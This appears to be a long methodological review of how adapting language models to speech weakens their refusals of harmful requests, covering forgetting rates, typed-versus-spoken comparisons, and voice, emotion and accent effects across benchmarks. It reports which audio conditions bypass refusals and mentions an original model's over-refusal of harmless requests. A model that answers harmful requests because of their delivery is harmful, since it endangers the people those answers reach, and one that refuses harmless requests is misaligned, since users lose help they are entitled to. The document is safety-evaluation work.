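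**Numerical precision.** Testers often reduce the precision of a model's weights to save memory, which is known as quantization. The rounding can change a reply when two tokens are almost equally probable, so comparing a quantized original with an unquantized adapted model would mix the effects of quantization and adaptation. Peng and colleagues left the effect of quantization on their results to future work. Processing prompts in groups can also change the rounding slightly. Lu and colleagues ran theirs one at a time.

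An adapted model can receive a typed request with no audio, with a silent recording, or with an unused audio placeholder still in the prompt. Only the request with no audio matches what the original model receives. A silent recording is still input, and even non-speech audio changed some models' results on typed prompts in Yang and colleagues' tests. In a model like Phi-4-Multimodal, a silent recording could switch on the LoRA correction for speech, so the tester would be measuring a modified backbone.

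Testers can check all these settings at once by using a model with a frozen backbone. With greedy decoding, the original and adapted models should give identical replies to typed prompts. If they don't, something in the set-up differs, and the tester should find it before measuring models whose backbones changed.

### Measuring forgetting through instructions

Lu and colleagues designed *Speech-IFEval* to measure how much instruction-following ability speech models lose. It doesn't test refusals, but it is one of the more careful attempts to compare adapted models with their originals.

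Each task combines a recording with a typed instruction, such as transcribing the speech, and adds a requirement unrelated to the recording. The model may have to answer in capital letters, use valid JSON (a data format), include a particular word or reason step by step. Lu and colleagues scored only whether the reply met this requirement, so a model could transcribe the speech badly and still pass. A program checked most of the requirements, and GPT-4o judged the step-by-step reasoning. The final score averages the results for three groups of tasks: closed questions, creative writing and step-by-step reasoning.

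The original text models can't hear the recordings, so Lu and colleagues built a reference system around each one. Three other models supplied a transcript of the speech, the speaker's emotion and the speaker's gender. The text model received this information as a line of text, followed by the same instruction. The forgetting rate is then

(adapted model's score − reference system's score) / reference system's score.

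SALMONN scored 36.89%, and its original, Vicuna 13B, scored 74.07%. SALMONN's forgetting rate, the change in score relative to the original, is (36.89 − 74.07)/74.07, or −50.20%. DeSTA2 scored 89.23%, and its original, Llama 3 8B, scored 92.53%, a forgetting rate of only −3.57%.

Training data may explain much of the difference. According to Lu and colleagues, SALMONN's training pairs encouraged rigid output, while DeSTA2 learned from answers written by its original model. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025), which describes a successor, explains that training targets written by the backbone itself don't pull it away from how it already writes. This could protect refusals too, provided the targets include some.

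The forgetting rate is a relative change, which works well for scores like these but badly for harmful-answer rates. A rise from 1% to 3% would count as a 200% increase, and the relative change from 0% would be undefined. Changes in harmful-answer rates are better reported in percentage points.

#### Turning the correction down

SALMONN scales its LoRA correction to Vicuna in proportion to a setting called α. Lu and colleagues lowered α at test time, without retraining. At α = 4, for example, the correction has one-eighth of its normal strength.

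| α | Instructions followed | Forgetting rate | Word error rate | Gender recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (normal) | 36.89% | −50.20% | 2.64% | 72.5% |
| 16 | 64.26% | −13.24% | 4.87% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 68.06% | −8.12% | 11.07% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 65.86% | −11.08% | 13.42% | 0.0% |

The word error rate is the number of transcription mistakes divided by the number of words spoken, and the last column shows how accurately the model identified the speaker's gender. Halving the correction recovered most of the lost ability, so the correction must have caused most of the loss. But SALMONN also needs the correction to process speech. At α = 4, the model made about four times as many transcription errors and almost never identified the speaker's gender correctly.

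The last row also shows a weakness in the forgetting rate. At α = 1, the correction has only one thirty-second of its normal strength, so the backbone is almost the original Vicuna. SALMONN still scores 11% below its reference, probably because it receives audio while the reference system reads text. The forgetting rate is therefore closer to the total loss in the three-measurement split than to the adaptation loss. To measure adaptation alone, a tester would have to give SALMONN the same line of text as the reference.

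The same technique could test typed refusals. With the correction switched off, an adapted model whose backbone is otherwise frozen should answer typed prompts exactly like the original. The tester could then strengthen the correction in steps and see at what strength harmful answers appear. SALMONN is a poor candidate because Vicuna refuses so little to begin with, but the test would work on a model that combines a LoRA correction with a well-trained chat model.

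### What vision research had already found

Researchers had already met this problem in models that accept images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured adaptation loss directly. They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B, a text model with extensive safety training, to accept images. Before training, they removed every example that automatic filters marked as unsafe, so that harmful training data could not explain the result. They tested the model on two collections of harmful typed prompts every 400 training steps.

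The harmful-answer rate rose as training went on, from an average of 10.4% in the original to 54.4% in the finished model, an adaptation loss of 44 points. Scores for general helpfulness on text hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

The team also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The original model, Llama 2 Chat, refused 68% of them, and the adapted model refused 19.6%. The original had been refusing too much, so some of the drop was an improvement. Including harmless prompts lets testers tell whether a model now refuses fewer requests of all kinds or has become worse specifically at refusing harmful ones.

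Lee and colleagues then added safety examples with images to the training. The harmful-answer rate on prompts with images fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, but the rate on typed prompts fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Safety training on spoken requests may likewise leave a speech model's refusals of typed requests damaged.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave vision-language models harmful questions with and without an image, and used the results without an image as a stand-in for the backbone's. On 1,110 questions, LLaVA-7B, which is built on Vicuna, answered 61.53% unsafely with the original image, 56.87% with a blank image and 1.91% with no image. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the images.

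A typed question to LLaVA still passes through weights that its developers changed during image training, so the result without an image is *b*, the adapted model's typed rate. The study never measured *a*, the original backbone's typed rate. Treating *b* as the backbone's rate assumes that *a* = *b*, which sets the adaptation loss to zero. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, this assumption would have put the backbone's harmful-answer rate at 54.4% instead of 10.4% and hidden the entire 44-point loss. The assumption is safe only when the backbone is frozen or when the software removes all changes to it for typed input.

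Liu and colleagues' main result still holds on the first set of questions despite this problem. A harmful-answer rate can't be below zero, so the adaptation loss can't exceed *b*, which was only 1.91%. Nearly all of the 61.53% must therefore have another cause. On their second set, of jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.73% without an image and 21.52% with one. Here adaptation could account for anywhere from none to more than half of the unsafe answers given with an image, and the only way to find out is to test Vicuna on the same prompts.

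### How much recent speech studies measured

Many recent studies test speech models with typed prompts, but fewer also test the models they were adapted from. Wang and colleagues tested both LLaMA-Omni and its original with typed prompts, whereas Roh and colleagues started from models that already accepted speech.

*SPIRIT* (2025) has the opposite gap in its table of baselines. It reports a harmful-answer rate of 0% for a Llama 3 text model on typed prompts and for Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni on ordinary speech. This compares *a* with *c* and leaves out *b*. The comparison is also a weak test, because prompts that every model refuses can't reveal a small loss of safety.

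*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten adapted models, but not their originals, on the 520 requests in AdvBench, both typed and spoken. The typed results are still informative because, as with LLaVA, adaptation can't have raised a model's rate of unsafe answers on these requests by more than the rate itself. That rate was 0.96% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 1.15% for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and 2.88% for DeSTA2.5-Audio. For Typhoon-audio it was 45.19%, which is too high to be very informative as a limit, so a tester would need the original.

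Testers can't fill such gaps by borrowing the original model's rate from another paper. Qwen2-Audio's rate on typed prompts was 2.31% in Feng and colleagues' study, 6.9% in Peng and colleagues', and 20.95% in Yang and colleagues' when counted by question, with no extra wording around the question. The three studies used different requests, judges and decoding methods, and their rates differ by more than many of the losses that testers want to measure.

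Similar results for typed and spoken requests also can't show whether adaptation weakened a model's refusals without a comparison to the original. Peng and colleagues found harmful-answer rates of 18.7% for typed requests and 19.5% for spoken ones in GLM-4-Voice, which converts speech into units from a fixed set. They suggest that this design may better preserve the safety of the text model. The nearly equal rates show that GLM-4-Voice treats speech and text alike, but it could have lost many of the original's refusals for both. Cuervo and colleagues' results make this a real possibility, because most of the model's loss in general ability was already present on typed questions.

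If the adapted model still refuses harmful requests when they are typed, that rules out general damage but doesn't show that the model will refuse the same requests in another form. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) shows this with text alone. The experimenters trained models to read transformed text that kept its original meaning. The models still refused harmful requests in plain text but often failed to refuse them in the transformed form. Adding refusal examples in plain text didn't fix this, but adding the same examples in the transformed form restored much of the lost safety.

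## Spoken prompts: the same words in different voices

Speaking a request aloud also changes its form without changing its meaning. A tester can measure the resulting speech-input loss, *c* − *b*, with only the adapted model and the same requests in typed and spoken form.

The typed and spoken prompts have to contain the same words. Text-to-speech software often mishandles symbols and other things that people write but don't say, so *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a test of voice assistants, used GPT-4o to rewrite each prompt to be easier to read aloud. If a model receives the original text when typed and the rewritten text when spoken, the subtraction includes the effect of the rewriting. The simplest solution is to type exactly the text that the speech software read out. A tester also has to check that the model recognized the words correctly, because mishearing changes the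 request.

### Three changes at once

Turning a typed request into a spoken one changes three things. The prompt now includes audio, the harmful words are in that audio instead of in text, and they are spoken in a voice with its own accent, speed and mood. Each change could affect refusals, and *c* − *b* measures their combined effect.

Two extra conditions can pull them apart:

| Rate | Typed part of the prompt | Recording |
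|---|---|---|
| *b* | instruction and harmful request | none |
| *s* | instruction and harmful request | silence |
| *h* | instruction and harmful request | a harmless sentence |
| *c* | instruction only | the harmful request |

The speech-input loss then splits into

*c* − *b* = (*s* − *b*) + (*h* − *s*) + (*c* − *h*).

The difference *s* − *b* is the effect of having any audio in the prompt. The difference *h* − *s* is the effect of having a voice in that audio while the request is still typed, and *c* − *h* is the effect of moving the request into the audio. The recordings should be equally long, *h* and *c* should use the same voice, and an instruction such as "Answer the request" should suit all four conditions. The harmless sentence, such as "It rained here yesterday," shouldn't ask for anything, or the model may respond to it instead of the typed request.

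A spoken request always has some voice, so *h* − *s* can only show the effect of a voice when its words are harmless. To learn whether a particular voice weakens refusals of spoken requests, the tester has to compare the same spoken request in different voices.

Yang and colleagues measured *s* − *b* without an instruction by adding audio to typed questions. They used silence and two kinds of random noise, one matched to the mean and variance of their spoken questions and one with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The largest change they found across the three kinds of audio, seven lengths and four models was 32.58 points in Qwen-Audio's harmful-answer rate, so the typical effect was smaller. They also counted by question, which can make a modest change in the model look large.

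Random noise significantly affected all four models, while silence affected Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio but left both sizes of SALMONN almost unchanged. The models' internal activations followed a similar pattern. In SALMONN, longer silences moved the activations gradually away from their text-only positions. In the Qwen models, silence of any length moved them abruptly to a new region. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's safety is hard to predict in that region, which fits the results but is difficult to test with two-dimensional maps.

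In a model like Phi-4-Multimodal, *s* − *b* could also come from the LoRA correction for speech, if a silent recording switches it on. A tester who finds a large effect of silence should therefore examine the correction before working on how the model handles speech.

### Newer models refuse speech and text about equally often

*VoxSafeBench* provides a direct comparison for newer models. Its plainly harmful requests cover twenty subcategories, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, in English and Chinese. Each request comes as typed text, as clean speech in a neutral voice, and as varied speech, in which the speaker's accent, age, gender and emotion differ from clip to clip. The team made most of the speech with CosyVoice 3, which imitates a voice from a short recording, and mixed public noise or classical music into 30% of the varied clips.

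The refusal rates, in percent, were as follows. "Thinking" marks a version that reasons before it replies, and GPT-4o-Audio did not accept typed prompts.

| | English, typed | English, clean | English, varied | Chinese, typed | Chinese, clean | Chinese, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
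| Mimo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 | – | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

For the open models (Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni), typed and spoken refusal rates never differed by more than 2.1 points. Gemini-3-Pro's refusal rate for English requests was almost ten points higher when they were spoken. The largest drop in refusal rate from typed to spoken requests was 4.4 points, for Gemini-3-Flash on varied Chinese speech.

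When refusal rates are close to 100%, small differences can still matter. Kimi-Audio's refusal rate in English fell by only 1.2 points between text and varied speech, but the share of requests it failed to refuse tripled, from 0.6% to 1.8%.

The team discarded every clip for which a speech recogniser's word error rate exceeded 5%. An English request of fewer than 20 words could therefore stay in the test only if the recogniser got every word right. This filter helps separate the effect of speech from that of misheard words, but it makes the test easier than real use. It also affected some accents more than others, removing 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the Chinese varieties.

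The scoring could also hide some losses. The judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3, counted a deflection as a refusal if it contained nothing harmful. A model that refuses typed requests but replies off topic to spoken ones would therefore appear equally safe on both. This may have raised Kimi-Audio's safety score on spoken requests. In another part of the benchmark, where an angry speaker asked about dangerous tools, about 81% of its replies were broken, off topic or too generic to mention the anger.

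In a separate test, the models classified the same kinds of harmful content as safe or unsafe. Kimi-Audio labeled 77.4% of the typed English items unsafe but only 58.5% of the clean spoken ones, a drop of 18.9 points, although its refusal rate fell by less than one point. Mimo-Audio's rate of unsafe labels rose from 12.3% to 81.0%. A tester therefore can't estimate the speech-input loss by having a model classify requests.

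#### The check with human voices

To check whether synthetic speech had distorted the results, the team had three people record some of the benchmark's scripts, then repeated the tests with only the audio changed. No overall result moved by more than 3.2 points, and the models ranked in nearly the same order.

However, these recordings came from the parts of the benchmark where the words are harmless and the risk comes from something else in the audio, such as an angry voice or a child in the background. They did not include the plainly harmful requests. The check makes it less likely that CosyVoice 3 causes unusual behaviour in general, but it doesn't confirm the refusal rates in the table.

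### Earlier studies found large gaps

Chen and colleagues had found a very different result in 2024, when they gave six speech models the 520 requests in AdvBench, both as text and as audio from Google's text-to-speech software. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| | Refused, typed | Refused, spoken | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.46% | 11.35% | 87.11 |
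| VITA | 95.19% | 26.73% | 68.46 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.35% | 37.12% | 49.23 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.88% | 57.50% | 35.38 |
| DiVA | 99.23% | 98.27% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.73% | 96.73% | 0.00 |

The LLaMA-Omni figures are identical to those that Wang and colleagues published a year later, so the two papers probably contain the same measurement and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Even in 2024, only four of the six models lost a large share of their refusals, while DiVA and Qwen2-Audio lost almost none. All six received the same recordings and were scored the same way, so neither the recordings nor the scoring can explain the difference.

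Peng and colleagues found a smaller gap on average. The twelve models they tested gave harmful answers to 17.0% of 246 plain requests when typed and 21.5% when spoken. Most of this difference comes from LLaMA-Omni, whose rate rose from 9.6% to 58.9%, which alone raised the twelve-model average by 4.1 points. Differences among the other eleven models largely cancelled out, adding only about 0.4 points. VITA's first version also did worse with speech, but SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers to spoken requests than to typed ones, which Peng and colleagues attribute to poor understanding of audio.

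Peng and colleagues also report inconsistent spoken rates for GLM-4-Voice, 19.5% in one place and 26.4% in a table that compares voices. The higher figure seems more plausible because the model scored between 24.8% and 32.5% with every other voice in that table. If it is right, the model's speech-input loss, measured against its typed rate of 18.7%, is 7.7 points instead of 0.8. That would weaken the suggestion that its way of converting speech into fixed units carries the text model's safety over to speech.

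### Models, prompts or scoring?

Differences between the models probably explain most of the disagreement. *VoxSafeBench* did not include LLaMA-Omni and VITA, which had the largest gaps, or the two Mini-Omni models. GPT-4o-Audio received spoken requests in all three studies, with similar results. It refused 98.65% of Chen and colleagues' requests and 97.0% of *VoxSafeBench*'s clean English ones, and gave harmful answers to 3.3% of Peng and colleagues'. If the choice of requests or judge could make a safe model appear unsafe, GPT-4o-Audio's results should have differed more between studies.

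Peng and colleagues' maps of activations also suggest that models differ. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but a single group when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they formed separate groups even when spoken. The developers of newer models may have added safety training on speech, as Microsoft did for Phi-4-Multimodal, but *VoxSafeBench* did not investigate how the models it tested came to refuse spoken requests.

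The difficulty of the requests is a less likely explanation. AdvBench consists of blunt requests that most chat models refuse, and LLaMA-Omni refused nearly all of them when typed, so its failure on speech didn't require unusually hard prompts. Easy requests could still hide a gap in the newer models, since little difference can show when a model refuses almost everything. When *VoxSafeBench* added single-turn jailbreaks to the English requests, Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% of the typed ones and 63.3% of the spoken ones, while Mimo-Audio refused 22.5% and 45.6%. Refusal rates for typed and spoken requests now differed in both models, but in opposite directions.

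The wording around the request could also explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found no change in Qwen2-Audio's refusals, and Peng and colleagues found that its harmful answers rose by only 0.4 points. But Yang and colleagues found a large loss of safety when a typed instruction asked for detailed steps. Testers who use only bare requests could miss a loss that appears when an app adds its own instruction.

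Scoring probably affected the size of the gaps more than their existence. Chen and colleagues' method counts an off-topic reply as a failure to refuse, while *VoxSafeBench* counts it as a refusal. For a model that often misunderstands speech, the first method overstates the safety lost with spoken input and the second understates it. Mini-Omni scores poorly on ordinary spoken questions, so confused replies may account for some of its 49-point drop. The evidence for LLaMA-Omni's gap is stronger because Peng and colleagues used a judge that looked for harmful content. Running LLaMA-Omni through *VoxSafeBench* would test the whole explanation directly, since the requests, speech and scoring would be the same as for the newer models.

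### Changing the speaker

These comparisons mostly rely on one synthetic voice or an average over many. Peng and colleagues also repeated their test with voices other than their default, a gender-neutral American voice from Google's software. They used male and female American voices, three other accents, and three other text-to-speech systems. Six people also recorded a subset of the requests. The table gives harmful-answer rates, in percent, for some of the models.

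| | Default | Male | Female | British | Indian | Australian | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 26.9 |
| SALMONN | 38.6 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 19.1 | 35.8 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
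| Average of all twelve | 22.1 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 21.5 |

The averages for the different voices stay within three points of each other, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the voice makes little difference. That conclusion does not hold for Qwen2-Audio, which gave harmful answers to 17 of the 246 requests (6.9%) when they were typed, 18 when they were spoken in the default voice, and 38 in each of the male and female voices. Its speech-input loss is therefore 0.4 points with one American voice and 8.5 points with two others. Gender is unlikely to be the reason, since the male and female voices gave the same result.

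The British accent halved SALMONN's harmful-answer rate and raised Spirit LM's by almost half. The harmful-answer rate alone doesn't show whether SALMONN became safer with British speakers or understood them less well and answered a different question.

The choice of text-to-speech system mattered less. Switching to any of the three alternative systems changed the result by at most 2.4 points for eleven of the twelve models, and by up to 6.8 points for Spirit LM. Human recordings gave results within 2.2 points of the default voice for every model except SALMONN. These recordings are better evidence about plainly harmful requests than the human check in *VoxSafeBench*, although they come from six PhD students who read only some of the requests.

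Changing the language had a larger effect than changing the voice, but translation also changes the words, so comparing languages doesn't isolate the effect of the voice.

### Emotion

Feng and colleagues examined emotion while keeping the words and the speaker the same. They used CosyVoice 2 to read the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at low, medium and high intensity. This produced 8,320 recordings. The team remade a recording if fewer than three people agreed on its emotion and intensity.

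GPT-4o judged whether each reply was unsafe, and a program searched the replies for refusal phrases. The spoken figures below are percentages averaged over the neutral voice and the five emotions.

| | Unsafe, typed | Unsafe, spoken | No refusal phrase, typed | No refusal phrase, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19 | 68.21 | 56.35 | 79.59 |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.46 | 73.55 | 30.38 | 75.19 |
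| SALMONN-7B | 23.65 | 28.12 | 19.81 | 86.95 |
| SpeechGPT | 19.04 | 15.06 | 8.85 | 29.61 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 4.88 | 1.15 | 10.13 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 4.98 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88 | 0.66 | 2.69 | 2.92 |

Typhoon-audio's speech-input loss is about 23 points whether measured by the judge or by refusal phrases. With speech, DeSTA2.5-Audio's unsafe rate fell by 2.22 points, and the share of its replies without a refusal phrase rose by only 0.23 points. SALMONN-7B's loss is 67.14 points measured by refusal phrases but only 4.47 measured by the judge. It seems to have stopped refusing without giving many more harmful answers, which fits its tendency to reply off topic.

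The spoken requests came with a typed instruction to respond to the speech, but the typed requests seem to have had no added instruction. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the instruction, as it did for Qwen2-Audio in Yang and colleagues' study.

The averages also hide how much the unsafe rate depended on the voice's emotion. SALMONN-7B's unsafe rate was 23.65% with typed prompts, 34.23% with the neutral voice and 21.73% with the fearful one. The neutral voice therefore gives a speech-input loss of 10.58 points, while the fearful voice gives a small gain in safety. MiniCPM-o-2.6 would look fairly safe in a test that used only the neutral voice, which raised its unsafe rate about two points above typed text. Intensely angry speech raised the rate to 16.92%, almost 16 points above typed text.

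No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, so adding one angry voice to a test doesn't cover the risk. The effect of intensity was irregular too. Feng and colleagues report that most models were least safe at medium intensity, but their figures show a clear peak there for only five of the ten models.

*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) also found that delivery alone can weaken refusals, even in a model that treats typed text and neutral speech alike.

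### Speed and recording quality

Neutral voices also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues' recordings of the AdvBench requests lasted 4.84 seconds on average, while Feng and colleagues' neutral recordings of the same 520 requests lasted 7.41 seconds, about 50% longer. Feng and colleagues used a different text-to-speech system, which produced slower speech or longer pauses. A tester comparing the two studies might attribute the effect of this difference to something else.

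Chen and colleagues tested how a speaker's speed, age, pitch and volume affect speech models' answers to ordinary questions. Most models coped well unless the speech was slower than half or faster than one and a half times normal speed. Age, pitch and volume had little effect within a wide range, except on VITA, which did worse with children's and high-pitched voices. These experiments measured how helpful the answers were. A model's refusals could be more or less sensitive to these changes than its general understanding, so the same limits may not apply to a safety test.

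The quality of the recording can matter more. Chen and colleagues compared questions that people had recorded on their own devices with synthetic readings of the same questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, VITA's answers scored 3.21 with synthetic speech and 2.15 with the real recordings. The other systems lost between 0.03 and 0.21 points. Real accents also seemed to cause more trouble than synthetic ones, although the two comparisons used different questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that text-to-speech software shifts accents towards standard English, which makes them easier to understand.

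The effect of a poor recording on the speech-input loss is hard to predict. The model may give fewer harmful answers if it no longer understands the request, but it will give more if it still understands the request and the unfamiliar sound keeps it from refusing. Testers who care about phone calls or noisy rooms therefore need recordings made under those conditions.

### Why one voice is not enough

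The following example uses invented numbers. Two adapted models receive 100 harmful requests, first typed and then spoken in four voices. The entries are harmful-answer rates, except in the last column.

| Invented data | Typed | Voice 1 | Voice 2 | Voice 3 | Voice 4 | Average speech-input loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 10% | 22% | 24% | 20% | 9 points |
| Model Y | 10% | 26% | 10% | 9% | 11% | 4 points |

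A tester who used only voice 1 would find no loss in model X and a loss of 16 points in model Y. Both results would be misleading, because model X is less safe with every other voice and model Y responds to every other voice as it does to typed text. The tester would also choose the wrong model as the safer one, and might retrain model Y's whole link between audio and text to fix a problem with one kind of speaker.

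A tester should have every voice read every request. If one voice read the requests about fraud and another read those about drugs, a difference between the voices' results could come from the topic rather than the voice. Using the same requests for every voice removes this problem. It also gives a separate speech-input loss for each voice, and the spread of these losses is as informative as their average. Testing 250 requests in eight voices takes 2,000 recordings, which are easy to produce with synthetic speech.

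The tester should choose the voices before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a voice afterward that makes a model look good or bad. The scoring must also give typed and spoken requests the same number of attempts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, whether the request is typed or spoken, and its attempts are independent. If the tester counts a spoken request as a failure when any of eight voices gets a harmful answer, the spoken failure rate will be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Compared with the 10% rate for a single typed attempt, this would look like a speech-input loss of 47 points, even though speech has no effect on this model's safety.

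People should record at least some of the requests. Their recordings should cover every topic and include the accents and devices that the model's users are likely to have. A person's recording differs from a stock synthetic voice in both the speaker and the method of production, so a difference in the model's responses could come from either. Software such as CosyVoice can imitate a voice from a short clip, so the tester could, with the speakers' consent, also make synthetic versions of the same people reading the same requests. Comparing each person's recording with its synthetic copy shows the effect of synthesis, and comparing the copies with one another shows the effect of the speaker.

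## Checking whether the model heard the request

The speech-input loss compares a typed request with a spoken one, so it means little if the model received a different request through the audio. A spoken request can go wrong at four points, and each has its own test.

| What went wrong | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The synthetic speech contained the wrong words | Run an independent speech recogniser on the recording | The recogniser makes mistakes of its own |
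| The model misheard the words | Ask the model for a transcript | The model may process speech differently when it transcribes |
| The model heard the words but didn't treat them as a request | Ask the model what the speaker wants | The question reveals that the speaker wants something |
| The model understood the request and answered anyway | Ask the model whether the request is harmful | A model's opinion of a request may not match what it refuses |

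Only the last row is a clear safety failure. Testers should put each question in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

### Checking the recording

A tester who made the recordings from typed prompts already has the true text and can compare a recogniser's transcript with it. The usual measure is the word error rate, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, dropped and inserted words and *N* is the number of words in the true text:

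word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose the true text is "Tell me how to steal the car that is parked outside", which has 11 words. Here are three possible transcripts.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Still harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me how to seal the car that is parked outside | 1 substitution | 1/11 = 9% | No |
| Tell me how not to steal the car that is parked outside | 1 insertion | 1/11 = 9% | No |
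| Tell us how to steal a car that's parked outside | 3 substitutions, 1 deletion | 4/11 = 36% | Yes |

A tester who kept every recording with a word error rate below 10% would keep the two that had lost the harmful request and discard the one that still contained it. Word error rate counts every word equally, but the harm in a request often depends on one or two words. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) notes that a lower word error rate doesn't always lead to better results in other uses of transcripts either.

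Counting wrong characters can match human judgments of transcripts better than counting wrong words. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed people pairs of transcripts and asked which was better. When the judges agreed unanimously, the transcript they chose had the lower word error rate 75.5% of the time and the lower character error rate 86.3% of the time. But changing "steal" to "seal" removes one character out of 51, an error rate of 2%, so the character error rate would also fail to show that the request was lost.

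A strict error limit, such as the 5% in *VoxSafeBench*, works better for short prompts, but a longer request could pass with its most important word wrong. A more direct method is to mark the words that make each request harmful and count the recordings in which the recogniser got any of them wrong.

The recogniser's transcript can also differ from the script when the speech is correct. For example, a recogniser may write "$200" where the script has "two hundred dollars", which counts as an error. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which tests whether speech models agree too readily with their users, checked its synthetic questions with the recogniser Whisper. The experimenters inspected by hand every clip with a character error rate above 0.1, paying particular attention to numbers and amounts of money.

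In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) resynthesised parts of 100 spoken dialogues from the same words to test whether the speech software adds errors. Whisper's word error rate rose by less than 0.1%. However, the original dialogues were already synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how synthetic speech compares with human speech.

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) combined both kinds of check in *SpeechJBB*. They made spoken versions of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in five languages, and a native speaker reviewed all the audio. An independent speech recogniser's word error rate ranged from 2.4% for Spanish to 7.2% for French, and was 5.4% for English. These rates show that the recordings were mostly intelligible, but they don't show how often errors fell on important words or what the tested models heard.

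### The model's own transcript

The tester can check what the adapted model heard by asking it to transcribe the request. If it writes "seal" instead of "steal", its harmless reply about sealing a car was not a refusal. The tester can also give these transcripts to the original model, as the next section describes.

A correct transcript doesn't guarantee that the model can use the words when it answers. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) joined pairs of recordings and gave them to four speech models. The models transcribed the joined speech almost as well as single recordings, with word error rates at most 1.3 points higher. But they did much worse on multiple-choice questions about joined clips of spoken command words. Audio-Flamingo-Next identified the word in a single clip 96.67% of the time but answered only 43.67% of the questions about two clips correctly. The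 second figure includes harder questions, such as which word came first, but a correct transcript would have contained the answers.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a cause by blocking attention, the mechanism that lets one position in a model's input or output draw information from another. Transcription generally suffered most when the reply could not draw directly on the audio. Question answering depended more on an indirect route, in which the text of the prompt takes in information from the audio and the reply then draws on that text. A model may therefore process speech differently when it transcribes than when it answers questions. The experiment did not include harmful requests. It shows only which routes matter more, because blocking attention also disturbs the rest of the network.

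A bad transcript can mislead as well. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni a clip with a question about which US president was forced to resign. Asked to transcribe it, the model wrote only "The ote". The team then converted the model's internal activations into the words they most resembled, and found "water", "gate", "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". "Nixon" was one of the answers offered in the prompt, but the list came after the audio, so it could not have affected the activations at the audio positions. The team chose this clip as its clearest case, but one clip is enough to show that a garbled transcript doesn't prove the model missed the content.

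Ceccatelli and colleagues' results suggest that a speech model can understand recordings it transcribes badly. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well the words matched, Voxtral's transcripts scored 94.62 in English and 48.94 in German. Yet it identified the topic of German recordings slightly more often than that of English ones (73.71% versus 72.88%). Discarding every German request that Voxtral transcribed badly would probably remove many that it had understood.

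### Asking what the speaker wants

A model can also recognise every word and still not respond to the speech as a request. *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) reports that models trained only to transcribe kept transcribing even when told to answer the question in the audio. Ceccatelli and colleagues had a similar problem with Audio Flamingo 3, which described or analysed the recordings instead of replying to the speaker. They made it transcribe each request first and then answer its own transcript. This produced usable replies, but it made the model something like a cascade, so the results are weak evidence of how it refuses requests when it answers audio directly.

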